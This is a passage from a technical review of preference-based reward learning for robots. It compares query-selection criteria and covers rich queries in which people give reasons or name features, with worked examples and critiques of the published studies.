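They also tested whether accurate weights in one traffic situation predicted good driving in others. Path error in new situations had a correlation of only 0.28 with weight error, but 0.92 with path error in the original situation. Once the weights were almost exactly right, the paths were right everywhere, but a robot that has asked only a few questions rarely gets that close. In a navigation task where each feature described one small area of the map, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because learning about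 one part of a building reveals little about another.

### Choosing the costliest possible mistake

Wilde and colleagues propose choosing the question by maximum regret. The robot considers two candidate weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and finds the best trajectory for each. It then calculates how much reward the person would lose if the robot acted on one candidate and the other was true:

score(w₁, w₂) = b(w₁) × b(w₂) × [loss from acting on w₁ when w₂ is true + loss from acting on w₂ when w₁ is true].

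The robot finds the highest-scoring pair and shows the person the two best trajectories. Whichever trajectory the person rejects, the robot rules out a potentially serious mistake.

If A and B are the only trajectories, confusing H1 with H2 loses one unit of reward in either direction, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. Confusing (2, 1) with (3, 0) loses no reward, so that pair scores zero. The original method measures the loss as a ratio of path costs instead of a difference, so that doubling all the weights does not change the score.

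Wilde and colleagues ran maximum regret 200 times per task in simulation, with 10 questions per run, and compared it with information gain. In a driving task with four features, the two methods did equally well by the end, although information gain had the more accurate weights. Maximum regret did better in the tasks with more features. In an extended driving task, its path error was close to zero by the eighth question, while information gain improved little after the sixth and ended with a median error of about 0.05. In a navigation task with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain reached a median error of zero by the eighth question, but its mean error was still about 0.15 because some runs went badly.

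Maximum regret also produced easier questions without an explicit model of ease, because two trajectories usually look different to the person when mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of reward. In the four-feature task, simulated people gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. The gap was smaller in the extended task (0.96 against 0.92), and both methods reached 0.99 in navigation.

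The main drawback of maximum regret is the planning it requires. The robot must find the best trajectory for every sampled weight vector, which meant solving 200 planning problems in the driving tasks. The solver sometimes returned a poor path, so Wilde and colleagues also searched a stored list for better ones. Maximum regret may be impractical where planning is slow or unreliable, as it often is for an arm with many joints. They did not test the method with people.

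### Asking only about what separates the best plans

Maximum regret works only for comparisons of whole trajectories. Information-directed reward learning (Lindner et al.) applies the same idea to other questions, such as requests to rate a single state or a short clip.

For example, a robot might have four moves in which to collect food for someone. It doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for ratings. Two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn, and the robot can solve the task with two questions instead of four.

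The algorithm repeatedly draws a reward function from the belief and finds the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for it, which gives a set of policies that might be optimal. It picks the two policies whose difference in expected reward, G₁ − G₂, is most uncertain. It then asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference, rather than about the whole reward function. If the belief is bell-shaped, this is the question that leaves the least variance in G₁ − G₂.

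Lindner and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, one swimming and one four-legged, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the swimming robot's average regret was 2.4 with information-directed learning, compared with 13.3 with information gain about the reward and 11.8 with random questions. For the four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. With information-directed learning, the first questions were about clips near the start and later ones moved further along as the robot's behaviour improved, while the other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor.

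The advantage was much smaller in other experiments. In the driving simulation, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. It learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few of them.

It is also slow. In the corridor tasks it took about 40 hours, against two or three for the simpler criteria, because it kept recalculating the candidate policies. Calculating them once, at the start, cut this to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot. The regrets rose to 7.6 and 12, still lower than with the simpler criteria. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward learned this way for one environment may not work in another. In the food example, if someone later opened a path to the pears, the robot would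 have learned nothing about them.

### Letting the designer define a good match

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis et al., 2024) lets the designer choose which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The robot then asks the question that gives the highest expected f between two weight vectors drawn from its belief after the answer.

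Calculated directly, this would require new samples for every question and every possible answer. Bayes' rule avoids the problem. The updated belief in w is b(w) × P(a | w, q) / P(a | q). Drawing two vectors brings in this expression twice, which puts P(a | q)² in the denominator, and weighting by the probability of the answer cancels one of the two factors. The score is

S(q) = Σ_a E[P(a | w, q) × P(a | w′, q) × f(w, w′)] / P(a | q)

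where E is the average over pairs w and w′ drawn independently from the current belief. One set of samples therefore serves for all the candidate questions.

Suppose f is 1 if w and w′ rank the same option higher out of A and B, and 0 otherwise. The smoother-versus-faster question scores 0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607, the probability that two draws from the updated belief rank the same option higher. The identical pair scores 0.5, the same as not asking. If f is instead the logarithm of the updated probability of w, the method selects the same question as ordinary information gain.

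Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first measures whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of questions. The second measures whether they give similar relative scores to a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, a published distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour. The designer can take the questions or trajectories from the environment where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different one.

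Three experiments tested this kind of transfer. One used artificial data with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In another, a simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient from questions about one model of arm, then applied the reward to a different model. The last used comments from a Reddit forum about pets to learn a measure of writing quality for a philosophy forum. In all three, every version tested learned a better-matching reward than information gain did. But the choice of f was not always straightforward. In the writing task, the version based on predicted answers eventually did better than the version based on trajectory scores, even when judged by trajectory scores.

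These versions of f do not require the robot to find the best trajectory for each weight vector, which makes the method more practical than maximum regret for complicated robots. However, the method needs examples that represent the new setting well, and it has to evaluate f for up to M² pairs of samples, where M is the number of samples. All the answers came from simulated people, whose choices agreed with their rewards about 95 per cent of the time.

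### When the choice of target matters

Choosing queries to improve behaviour helps most when much of the reward function never affects what the robot does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a criterion aimed at regret with information gain about the reward in grid worlds. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting squares, the regret criterion reduced the true regret to zero by step 50, while information gain lagged behind. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two criteria did about equally well. This is probably because an agent with only two starting squares never visits much of the grid, while one that can start anywhere needs to know about all of it.

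*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar idea in medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and an algorithm uses their answers to decide who should get a treatment. The algorithm scores each question by how much information the answer would give about the proportion of similar patients for whom the treatment is preferable, since the decision depends only on that proportion.

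A behaviour-based criterion is the better choice for a robot that will do one known task and can plan quickly. Ordinary information gain is safer if the robot will reuse the weights in situations that nobody can yet describe. If the designer has examples of those situations, the generalised criterion can use them.

### Hundreds of questions for an assistive device

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) compared selection criteria on a harder problem, using simulated users of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The features are measured outcomes for the user, such as the energy spent on walking. A new setting's effect on a particular person's outcomes is not known in advance, so the device has to learn these effects while it learns how the person values the outcomes. For each question, the user tries one new setting and compares it with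 the previous one.

Park and Collins compared random settings, information gain and a new criterion, boundary lookahead. Their version of information gain scores a setting as if the device's prediction of the outcomes were correct. Boundary lookahead starts with 32 settings whose outcomes the device could learn to predict better. The device also cannot yet tell whether the user would prefer each of these settings to the last setting. For each candidate question, the device calculates how each possible answer would change the two models and how much uncertainty about the 32 comparisons would remain. It then asks the question that it expects to reduce this uncertainty most.

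The test used 30 simulated users, eight device settings and eight outcomes. Rewards were curved functions of the outcomes instead of weighted sums. The device had to predict preferences between new pairs of outcomes with an error rate of at most 10 per cent. To reach this level, random selection needed about 958 questions, information gain 563 and boundary lookahead 413. Boundary lookahead took 1.15 seconds to choose a question and information gain took 0.78, a trivial difference when each trial takes about two minutes.

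Even 413 questions would take nearly 14 hours of trials. So many were needed partly because the two options in many test pairs were almost equally good. On pairs with a reward gap of at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the conditions. With the largest number of outcomes tested, information gain needed more questions than random selection. It also did worse than random selection on the pairs with the largest reward gaps. Park and Collins suggest that in high dimensions, information gain concentrates on regions with little data, where the sampled reward functions differ only because of how each one extrapolates. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage in both cases.

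No real users have tested the method. In the main comparison, the simulated users' rewards came from the same family of smooth functions that the device used to model them. Park and Collins tried three other families, and boundary lookahead still worked well, but they did not report results for the other two criteria. The figures are also weak evidence about ordinary trajectory comparisons, because a robot that can calculate Φ before it shows a trajectory does not need to learn what its own settings do.

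Better predictions of preferences did not always lead to better settings for the user. After 1,000 questions, information gain and boundary lookahead led to about equally good settings when the device could use its full range. Boundary lookahead led to better settings when Park and Collins restricted four of the eight settings and made the device choose again without asking further questions.

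## Questions with several answer parts

A robot can need hundreds of comparisons, even well-chosen ones, partly because each gives at most one bit of information. The robot's uncertainty about a two-way answer cannot exceed log₂2 = 1 bit, and the gain is smaller if the person is unsure which option to choose. One bit can halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so a robot choosing among 1,000 equally likely weight vectors would need about ten comparisons if the person never made a mistake, and more if the answers were noisy.

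Adding a second part to an answer raises the limit on how much information it can provide. If the person picks one of two trajectories and also names one of seven features, there are 2 × 7 = 14 possible answers, and the limit becomes log₂14 = 3.8 bits. In principle, three perfect answers of this kind could single out one of 14³ = 2,744 weight vectors.

A second answer part, such as a reason for the choice, can also resolve ambiguities that any number of similar comparisons would leave open. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm learning to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every pair the robot shows, the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the person always picks the large one. These choices could equally reflect a preference for red or for size. When the robot later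 meets a large blue box and a small red one, it may reach for the red one. If the person had once added "because it's larger", the robot would have had evidence against the colour explanation.

### Asking which feature decided it

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu and colleagues introduced the rich query, which asks two questions about the same pair of trajectories. The robot first asks which trajectory the person prefers, then which feature was most responsible for that preference. The answer is a = (c, f), where c is the choice and f is the named feature.

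The choice follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula, with its own rationality coefficient β_c. The named feature needs a new model. Each feature contributes w_f × ΔΦ_f to the difference in reward between the two trajectories, and people should tend to name the feature with the largest contribution:

P(f | w, q) = exp(β_f |w_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β_f |w_i ΔΦ_i|)

where i runs over all the features and β_f describes how reliably the person names the right one. A feature is unlikely to come up if the person doesn't care about it or if the two trajectories hardly differ in it.

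In the running example, A is smoother and B is faster. For someone with weights H1 = (2, 1), the contributions of smoothness and speed have sizes 2 and 1. With β_f = 1, this person names smoothness with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.731. Someone with weights H2 = (1, 2) names it with probability 0.269.

To get the probability of the whole answer, the robot multiplies the two parts:

P(c, f | w, q) = P(c | w, q) × P(f | w, q).

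This assumes that the parts are conditionally independent given the reward, which Basu and colleagues describe as a design choice. With β_c = β_f = 1, the four possible answers have these effects:

| Answer | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smoothness | 0.534 | 0.072 | 0.881 |
| A, speed | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.5 |
| B, smoothness | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.5 |
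| B, speed | 0.072 | 0.534 | 0.119 |

The information gain is 0.287 bits, versus 0.160 bits for the comparison alone. Two separate comparisons with the same ΔΦ would also give 0.287 bits, but the person would have to watch two pairs of trajectories instead of one.

The feature question can be useful even when the comparison is uninformative. If A is both smoother and faster, people with either set of weights prefer A, so the robot learns nothing from the choice. But someone with H1 names smoothness as the reason with probability 0.731, compared with 0.269 for someone with H2, so the second part of the answer provides 0.160 bits on its own.

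Before asking, the robot has to consider every pair (c, f) that the person might give. It predicts each one by averaging over its belief, and then calculates volume removal as before:

P(c, f | q) = Σ_w b(w) × P(c | w, q) × P(f | w, q)

V(q) = 1 − Σ_c Σ_f P(c, f | q)².

With seven features, the second sum has 14 terms. Basu and colleagues used this criterion and mentioned information gain as an alternative. Volume removal has the same flaw here as with plain comparisons. In the running example, it gives the maximum score of 0.75 to showing one trajectory twice and 0.739 to the smoother-versus-faster pair. Information gain is therefore the better choice for rich queries.

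### Features that a person wants less of

The paper prints the feature model differently from the version above. It takes the absolute value of only the feature difference, so the numerator is exp(β_f w_f |ΔΦ_f|). Its later formula for estimating how noisy people's answers are takes the absolute value of the whole product. The two versions give the same results when all the weights are positive, but very different results when one is negative.

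Suppose the carrying robot has a third feature, closeness to people, and the user gives it a weight of −3. The weights for smoothness and speed are still 2 and 1. The robot shows two trajectories that differ by one unit in each feature, and β_f = 1.

| Feature | Weight | Probability of naming it, printed model | Probability of naming it, noise-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 2 | 0.727 | 0.245 |
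| Speed | 1 | 0.268 | 0.090 |
| Closeness to people | −3 | 0.005 | 0.665 |

Closeness matters most to this user, but under the printed model they would almost never name it. If they did, the robot would start to infer, wrongly, that the user likes being crowded, because the model makes that answer about 136 times as likely from someone whose weight for closeness is +3 as from someone whose weight is −3. The user's choice between the trajectories might correct this, but it would have to outweigh that very strong evidence.

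The noise-fitting formula gives both users the same probability of naming closeness. The robot then uses the named feature to infer how much that feature matters, and the user's choice to infer whether the user wants more or less of it.

The printed formula is probably a mistake, because the paper's text also refers to the absolute value of the weighted difference. It is unclear which version the experiments used, and the difference could matter, since one of the driving features rises as the car nears the edge of the road and most people would give that feature a negative weight. Anyone using the printed formula would have to define every feature so that more of it is better, which requires knowing the signs of the weights in advance.

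### Simulated drivers and ten real ones

Basu and colleagues tested rich queries on driving, with seven features that included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. They built 7,000 candidate queries from 40 traffic situations and 19 reward functions, excluding implausible ones, such as those that rewarded crashing. Every trajectory was the best under some reward function. They then simulated users with 20 different true weight vectors and let the robot ask each user up to 40 queries, either all comparisons or all rich queries.

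When the simulated users never made mistakes, rich queries did better on all four of the paper's measures. The robot gave more probability to the true weights and to weights close to them, its best estimate was better aligned with the truth, and its regret was lower. The improvement was much clearer in the probability of the true weights (F = 374, where F compares the size of an effect with the scatter in the data) than in alignment (F = 4.9) or regret (F = 10.1). This may be because comparisons alone already found roughly the right direction, and the named features mainly made the robot more certain of it.

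Basu and colleagues then added realistic noise to the simulated users' answers and ran each condition 100 times per weight vector. Rich queries again did better on every measure. This result is harder to interpret because the two methods had different noise levels, based on a pilot in which people compared trajectories more accurately when they also named a feature. The simulation with perfect users better isolates the value of the extra answer. In a further test, when simulated users named features at random, the robot's performance fell to roughly that of comparisons alone.

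The human study had 10 participants, all students with at least a year's driving experience. Each answered 20 comparison queries and 20 rich queries, and could skip a feature question if unsure. The robot learned one reward function from each set. In 10 new traffic situations, participants then chose between the best trajectories under the two reward functions. They chose the trajectory based on rich queries 74 per cent of the time. They also rated the car using that reward function higher for doing what they wanted and for being a car they would like to ride in. They rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7, and most thought the questions had made them better at comparing trajectories.

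A preference of 74 per cent is substantial, even from a small group of similar people. But both the simulations and the study matched the methods on the number of queries, not on time or effort. Twenty rich queries contain 40 questions, so the participants gave the robot twice as many answers in that condition. A fairer test might have set 20 rich queries against 30 comparisons.

In the running example, a rich query is worth two comparisons, so it saves time if the person can answer it in less than twice the time a comparison takes. This seems likely, because someone who has just watched two trajectories doesn't need to watch them again to name a feature. But the person has to understand the features. They can probably judge "speed" or "distance from other cars", but a feature that a neural network has extracted from camera images may not have a name.

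### A preference for every feature

A person who names only the most important feature reveals little about the others. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks about every feature. In its main task, a person chooses between two mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell, then says which mushroom's colour they prefer, which one's smell they prefer, and so on.

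These answers show which way the person wants each feature to go, but not how they would trade one feature off against another. In the running example, a person with H1 and a person with H2 would both prefer A's smoothness and B's speed. If neither made mistakes, their feature preferences would be identical, and only the overall choice would tell them apart.

Instead of maintaining a belief over all possible weights, Peng and colleagues fit a single reward function. They do this by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the function predicts the person's answers badly:

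L = (1 − λ) × L_choice + λ × L_feature.

The mixing number is written λ here because β is the rationality coefficient, though the paper calls the mixing number β. L_choice is the sum of −log P(c) over all the overall choices, with P(c) from the Bradley–Terry formula. L_feature is the same sum over the feature preferences, with each probability computed from only that feature's part of the reward. At λ = 0, the program uses only the overall choices, and at λ = 1, it uses only the feature preferences. Peng and colleagues tried several values of λ and found that 0.5 worked best.

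In the "pragmatic" part of the method, the person describes in words which features mattered for their choice, and the program assumes that the rest did not. It then creates new training data by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options.

In the paper's example, each option has two features. The person prefers a₁ = (0, 1) to a₂ = (10, 2) and says that the first feature decided it, perhaps because it measures poison. The program swaps the options' second features to get (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the person would prefer (0, 2) here too.

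The effect on the weights follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. The feature difference is (−10, −1) in the original pair and (−10, 1) in the new one. With β = 1, the probabilities of the two recorded preferences are

1/(1 + exp(10w₁ + w₂)) and 1/(1 + exp(10w₁ − w₂)).

For any given w₁, the product of these probabilities is highest when w₂ = 0, so the invented comparison pushes the weight of the unmentioned feature towards zero. The program can swap any combination of unmentioned features, so k unmentioned features allow up to 2^k − 1 new comparisons. If someone mentions one of six mushroom features, the program can add up to 31 comparisons to the real one.

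But people may leave out a feature they do care about. Suppose someone with weights H1 prefers the smoother option A and mentions only smoothness. Swapping the speeds creates a pair in which A is both smoother and faster. The person would prefer A there too, so the new label is correct. But together the two comparisons push the estimated weight of speed towards zero, although its true value is 1. Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious of two ways to create data, swapping only the values in the pair the person saw instead of trying every possible value. This limits the problem, but one omission can still produce many misleading comparisons.

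In simulations with perfect answers, feature preferences and swapping each helped the program learn from fewer examples, and using both worked best. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which makes sense because swapping then creates the most data and the assumption behind it is most accurate. Peng and colleagues also tested the method on flight booking, using GPT-4 to turn descriptions that people had written for an earlier study into lists of relevant features. Averaged over 20 reward functions, learning was again faster with the full method than with comparisons alone.

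They then recruited 36 people and divided them into three groups of 12. One group answered only comparisons, another also gave a preference for every feature, and the third used the full method, which added descriptions. Each person answered 30 queries. The full method learned the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

The group that gave a preference for every feature found the task harder than the comparison group did (p = 0.02). It was also more frustrated and took longer. The group using the full method did not differ significantly from the comparison group on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. This is plausible but not well established, because the paper describes the full method as asking for the same feature preferences plus a description, which should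 be more work. With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

The participants were also applying reward functions that Peng and colleagues gave them, not their own preferences. They had been trained to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they knew exactly which features mattered. A person choosing how a robot should carry their coffee may not know exactly which features matter to them.

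### Reasons in the person's own words

Several newer methods ask for reasons more flexibly. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the person picks the better of two clips and ticks one or more reasons from a fixed list. This suits choices made for several reasons, since a rich query would allow only one. The reward model is a neural network with an extra output that learns to predict the ticked reasons, so the reasons also shape how the network represents a trajectory.

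*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name some of the aspects on which they compare trajectories. They watch two complete trajectories and say which is better on each aspect. A single reward model takes an aspect's name as input and scores a trajectory on that aspect. People therefore don't have to make an overall choice when one trajectory is faster and the other is safer. However, separate scores for speed and safety do not determine how much each should count, and the robot still needs those weights to choose its actions.

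Hwang and colleagues report the strongest results, using a method called ReCouPLe. The person makes a choice and gives a reason in a short sentence, such as "because it avoids collisions". A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the reason into another list of the same length, ψ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

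φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

Each part contributes to the reward, and training encourages the contribution of φ_reason to account for the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also encourages φ_rest to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards. In the box example, the preference then has to come from size, and colour, which belongs in φ_rest, should make no difference. A further term keeps φ_reason from making up the whole reward, because φ_rest may contain other things that matter for the task.

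Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task, and in testing they swapped the colours. When they trained on two tasks together, the network that learned from comparisons alone predicted the right preference in 60 per cent of the picking tests, and the one that used the stricter version of ReCouPLe did so in 82 per cent. With camera images as input, the figures were 17 and 71 per cent. The 17 per cent is well below chance, which means that the network using comparisons alone had mostly learned to follow colour. But with four tasks and no images, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than comparisons alone on one task.

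How the training used the reasons also mattered. Hwang and colleagues adapted Peng and colleagues' method by adding a separate loss for the reason, without splitting φ. In the picking tests without images, this raised accuracy only from 60 to 62 per cent. Such a loss rewards the network for recognising size but does not stop it from also using colour.

People would not have to explain every choice. When Hwang and colleagues kept only a quarter of the reasons, accuracy on the same picking test was still 78 per cent. They suggest that a robot could ask for a reason only when one is likely to help, but they did not test this, nor did they choose the comparisons actively.

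In the cube tests, the reason given was always that the cube was larger, which comes close to telling the robot the answer, so a separate test with varied reasons is more convincing. In that test, the arm had to push an object, and the background colour was correlated with the better behaviour during training. After Hwang and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, a network trained on comparisons alone scored 23 per cent on one pushing task and 11 per cent on another, while the less strict version of ReCouPLe scored 79 and 90 per cent. On a task that the network had never seen, accuracy rose from 55 per cent with comparisons alone to 63 per cent with the less strict version and 66 per cent with the stricter one.

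All these reasons came from simulated people. In the tests with varied reasons, a formula chose each reason according to how much its feature had favoured the chosen trajectory, so it rarely cited a feature that counted against the choice. Real people may give vague reasons or make up plausible ones afterwards. The results show that accurate reasons can correct a serious error in reward learning, but they don't measure how accurate real people's reasons are.

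Collecting more kinds of feedback does not always help, even in simulation. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in 10 environments and trained a separate reward model on each kind. The two kinds that described features of the behaviour, instead of judging whole trajectories, generally gave the best results. When they averaged all six reward models, the combination matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than the average single kind in a walking task.

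These were separate pieces of feedback, not parts of one answer, so the study does not test rich queries directly. The descriptive feedback also gave the learner accurate scores for 10,000 groups of similar situations, which no person could provide.

### When the second question follows from the first

All these methods assume that the person's reward stays the same while they answer. But a driver who is usually calm may become impatient behind a slow car and then care more about speed. If the robot asks questions before and after this change, the answers may contradict each other, and a model with a single set of weights treats the contradiction as noise.

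*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) proposed questions that can detect such changes. A hierarchical query begins with a short clip that sets the scene, such as another car cutting in. The person then chooses between two ways for their own car to continue. The next pair of trajectories starts where the chosen one ended, so the person makes their second choice after seeing the consequences of the first.

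The model gives the person a small number of moods, each with its own reward weights. A second set of weights, u, describes how events change the mood. After a trajectory with feature totals Φ, the person is in mood m with probability

P(m | Φ) = exp(u_m·Φ) / Σ_k exp(u_k·Φ)

where k runs over all the moods. The idea is that people move towards the mood that they think would have served them better. Someone who has just let another car cut in may feel that they should have driven more aggressively. The general model also includes a starting tendency for each change of mood, which the designer sets. In the experiments, there were two moods and every change was equally natural to begin with.

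The robot never observes the mood, so it adds up the probabilities of all the possibilities:

P(c₁, c₂ | w, u, q) = Σ_m₁ P(m₁ | Φ₀) P(c₁ | w_m₁) × Σ_m₂ P(m₂ | Φ₁) P(c₂ | w_m₂).

Here Φ₀ belongs to the opening clip and Φ₁ to the trajectory the person chose first. The first choice affects the second because it determines which events the person sees and which pair comes next.

Suppose the carrying robot's user has weights H1 when relaxed and H2 when rushed. They first choose a smooth but slow trajectory, and the wait leaves them rushed with probability 0.7. If the second pair also has a smoother and a faster option, they choose the smoother one with probability 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.408. If they choose the smoother option first and the faster one second, the two answers cancel out in the fixed-weight model, but in the hierarchical model they are evidence that slow trajectories make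 this person impatient.

This extra detail gives the robot much more to learn. With five driving features and two moods, it has to estimate 10 reward weights and five numbers for the changes of mood. Basu and colleagues used volume removal over the four possible pairs of answers to choose queries from 10,000 candidates. With simulated users, the robot eventually learned the weights for both moods and the numbers for the changes of mood, even when the answers were noisy. It learned each mood's weights faster when the user spent more time in that mood, and it learned the changes of mood most slowly. Active selection clearly sped up learning for only one of the two moods. The simulations ran for 600 queries with perfect users and 2,000 with noisy ones, far more than most people would answer.

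The user study had 10 participants. To keep the number of questions manageable, the researchers first used 50 hierarchical queries to learn a general starting belief, then refined it for each person. Participants rated trajectories based on the learned weights higher than those based on altered or random weights. But the two moods the robot learned for each person were almost the same; their average rewards differed by only 6 to 12 per cent. Participants' ratings also did not depend significantly on which mood they were supposed to be in.

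In his thesis, Bıyık extended the method to more than two options per step. He calls the evidence on changing preferences inconclusive. This may be because safe, legal driving leaves little room for different moods to show, or because a car cutting in on a screen does not anger people the way a real one does.

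## Treating the answer parts as independent or dependent

A robot that hears "A, because it's smoother" has to decide how much the reason tells it beyond the choice. For any person and any rich query, the probability of the two-part answer is exactly

P(c, f | w, q) = P(c | w, q) × P(f | c, w, q).

This is a rule of probability, so it holds however people answer. The last factor is the probability that someone with weights w names feature f after making choice c. Basu and colleagues replace it with P(f | w, q), which leaves out the choice.

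Basu and colleagues treat the two parts as independent given the reward because a person can get the comparison wrong and still know which feature matters. Someone who cares most about speed may press the wrong button, choose the slower trajectory and then correctly name speed. Under the independence assumption, the robot can still learn from the named feature. They also mention an untested alternative in which the feature depends on the choice and is probable only when the sign of its weighted difference matches that choice.

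*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the same assumption for more kinds of feedback. It treats demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off as noisy choices from a set of options, and multiplies their probabilities, explicitly assuming that the signals are conditionally independent given the reward. That is plausible for a demonstration on Monday and a press of the off switch on Friday, but less so for a choice and its reason, which come from one person looking at one pair of trajectories within a few seconds.

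### A model in which the reason has to fit the choice

The untested alternative needs a formula before anyone can compare it with independence. A feature's contribution, w_f ΔΦ_f, favours A if it is positive and B if it is negative. Let S(c, w) be the set of features that favour the chosen option for someone with weights w. The person then names a feature from this set, and tends to name the one with the largest contribution:

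P(f | c, w, q) = exp(β_f |w_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β_f |w_i ΔΦ_i|)

where i runs over the features in S(c, w). Any feature outside the set has probability zero.

This formula, called the strict dependent model below, is one reading of Basu and colleagues, who mention the choice in only one sentence, where they require a sign "consistent with the weight vector". The independent model is the earlier formula, which uses the absolute value of the whole product w_f ΔΦ_f and a sum over all the features. Both rationality coefficients are 1 throughout.

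### Counting one preference twice

In the running example, H1 = (2, 1) and H2 = (1, 2). If the person answers "A, smoothness", treating the two parts of the answer as independent raises the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.881, because each part multiplies the odds of H1 by e.

In the strict dependent model, anyone who chooses A must give smoothness as the reason. Both candidate people like smoothness and speed, so smoothness is the only feature that favours A for either of them. The reason therefore has probability 1 under both H1 and H2 and gives no evidence for either, so the probability of H1 stays at 0.731, its value after the choice alone. The expected information from the query is 0.160 bits, compared with 0.287 bits under independence.

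If people answer this way, a robot that assumes independence counts the same preference twice. Its predicted error rate for H1 is 12%, but the actual rate is 27%. Repeated answers make the robot more overconfident. After three answers of "A, smoothness" to similar pairs, it gives H1 a probability of 0.998 when 0.953 would be right, so the actual error rate is about 19 times the predicted one.

Double counting also distorts how the robot combines rich queries with other evidence. Suppose the person answers "A, smoothness" and then, in a plain comparison of a similar pair, chooses the faster option. The two choices should cancel and leave the probability of H1 at 0.5. If the robot treats the parts of the rich answer as independent, it gives that answer twice the weight of the plain one, and the probability of H1 ends at 0.731.

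Adding features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are three features, with H1 = (2, 1, 1), H2 = (1, 1, 2) and ΔΦ = (1, 1, −1), so that A is better on the first two features and B on the third. The choice "A" alone raises the probability of H1 to 0.638. Naming the first feature then raises it to 0.720 in the strict dependent model and to 0.827 under independence. The reason now provides some evidence, because the person could have named the second feature instead, but assuming independence still overstates it.

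Basu and colleagues report that their algorithm tended to pick pairs of trajectories that differed in very few features. When two trajectories differ in only one feature, or trade one feature against one other, a person can name only one feature as a reason that fits their choice. The algorithm may therefore have favoured pairs for which the reason added little information to the choice, although rich queries still produced better driving in the human study.

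### When the answer contradicts itself

The person could also answer "A, speed", although B is the faster option. If the two parts are treated as independent, they cancel and the belief stays at 0.5. The strict dependent model gives this answer a probability of zero under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the robot's updated belief is undefined.

The strict model also fails when someone chooses the option that is worse in every respect. No feature favours that option, so the set S(c, w) is empty and there is no feature to choose. People will occasionally give both kinds of answer, so the strict model is useful for studying the effects of dependence but unusable on a robot without some allowance for error.

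### Evidence that only the combination carries

Treating the answer parts as independent can also make the robot miss evidence. In an example with the same pair of trajectories, the robot doesn't know whether the person wants more or less of the two features. The person wants more smoothness and more speed under H1 = (1, 1), and less of both under H2 = (−1, −1).

The two options are tied for both people, so each chooses A with probability 0.5 and the choice carries no information. The two contributions are also equal in size, so each person names smoothness half the time, and the named feature alone carries no information either. A robot that assumes independence multiplies these two probabilities, which are the same for both people, and learns nothing from the answer.

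In the strict dependent model, the choice and the named feature together identify the hypothesis. Someone with H1 who chooses A does so because it is smoother, and names smoothness. Someone with H2 who chooses A does so because it is slower, and names speed. The answers "A, smoothness" and "B, speed" therefore prove H1, while "A, speed" and "B, smoothness" prove H2. The query yields one bit of information, the most any query could yield with only two hypotheses.

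The effect does not require an exact tie. With H1 = (2, 1) and H2 = (−2, −1), the choice gives 0.160 bits. The contributions are the same size for both people, so under independence the reason adds nothing. In the strict dependent model, the query again gives 1 bit. A robot that assumes independence loses information whenever it is unsure of a feature's sign, because a reason shows the direction of a preference only when combined with the choice.

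Jeon and colleagues describe a similar loss in a different setting. A person who can correct a robot, instruct it or switch it off chooses which of these to do. If they switch it off, they have decided that a correction would not be enough. A robot that interprets only the signal, and ignores the decision to send that kind of signal, discards evidence about the reward.

### Pairs on which the models agree

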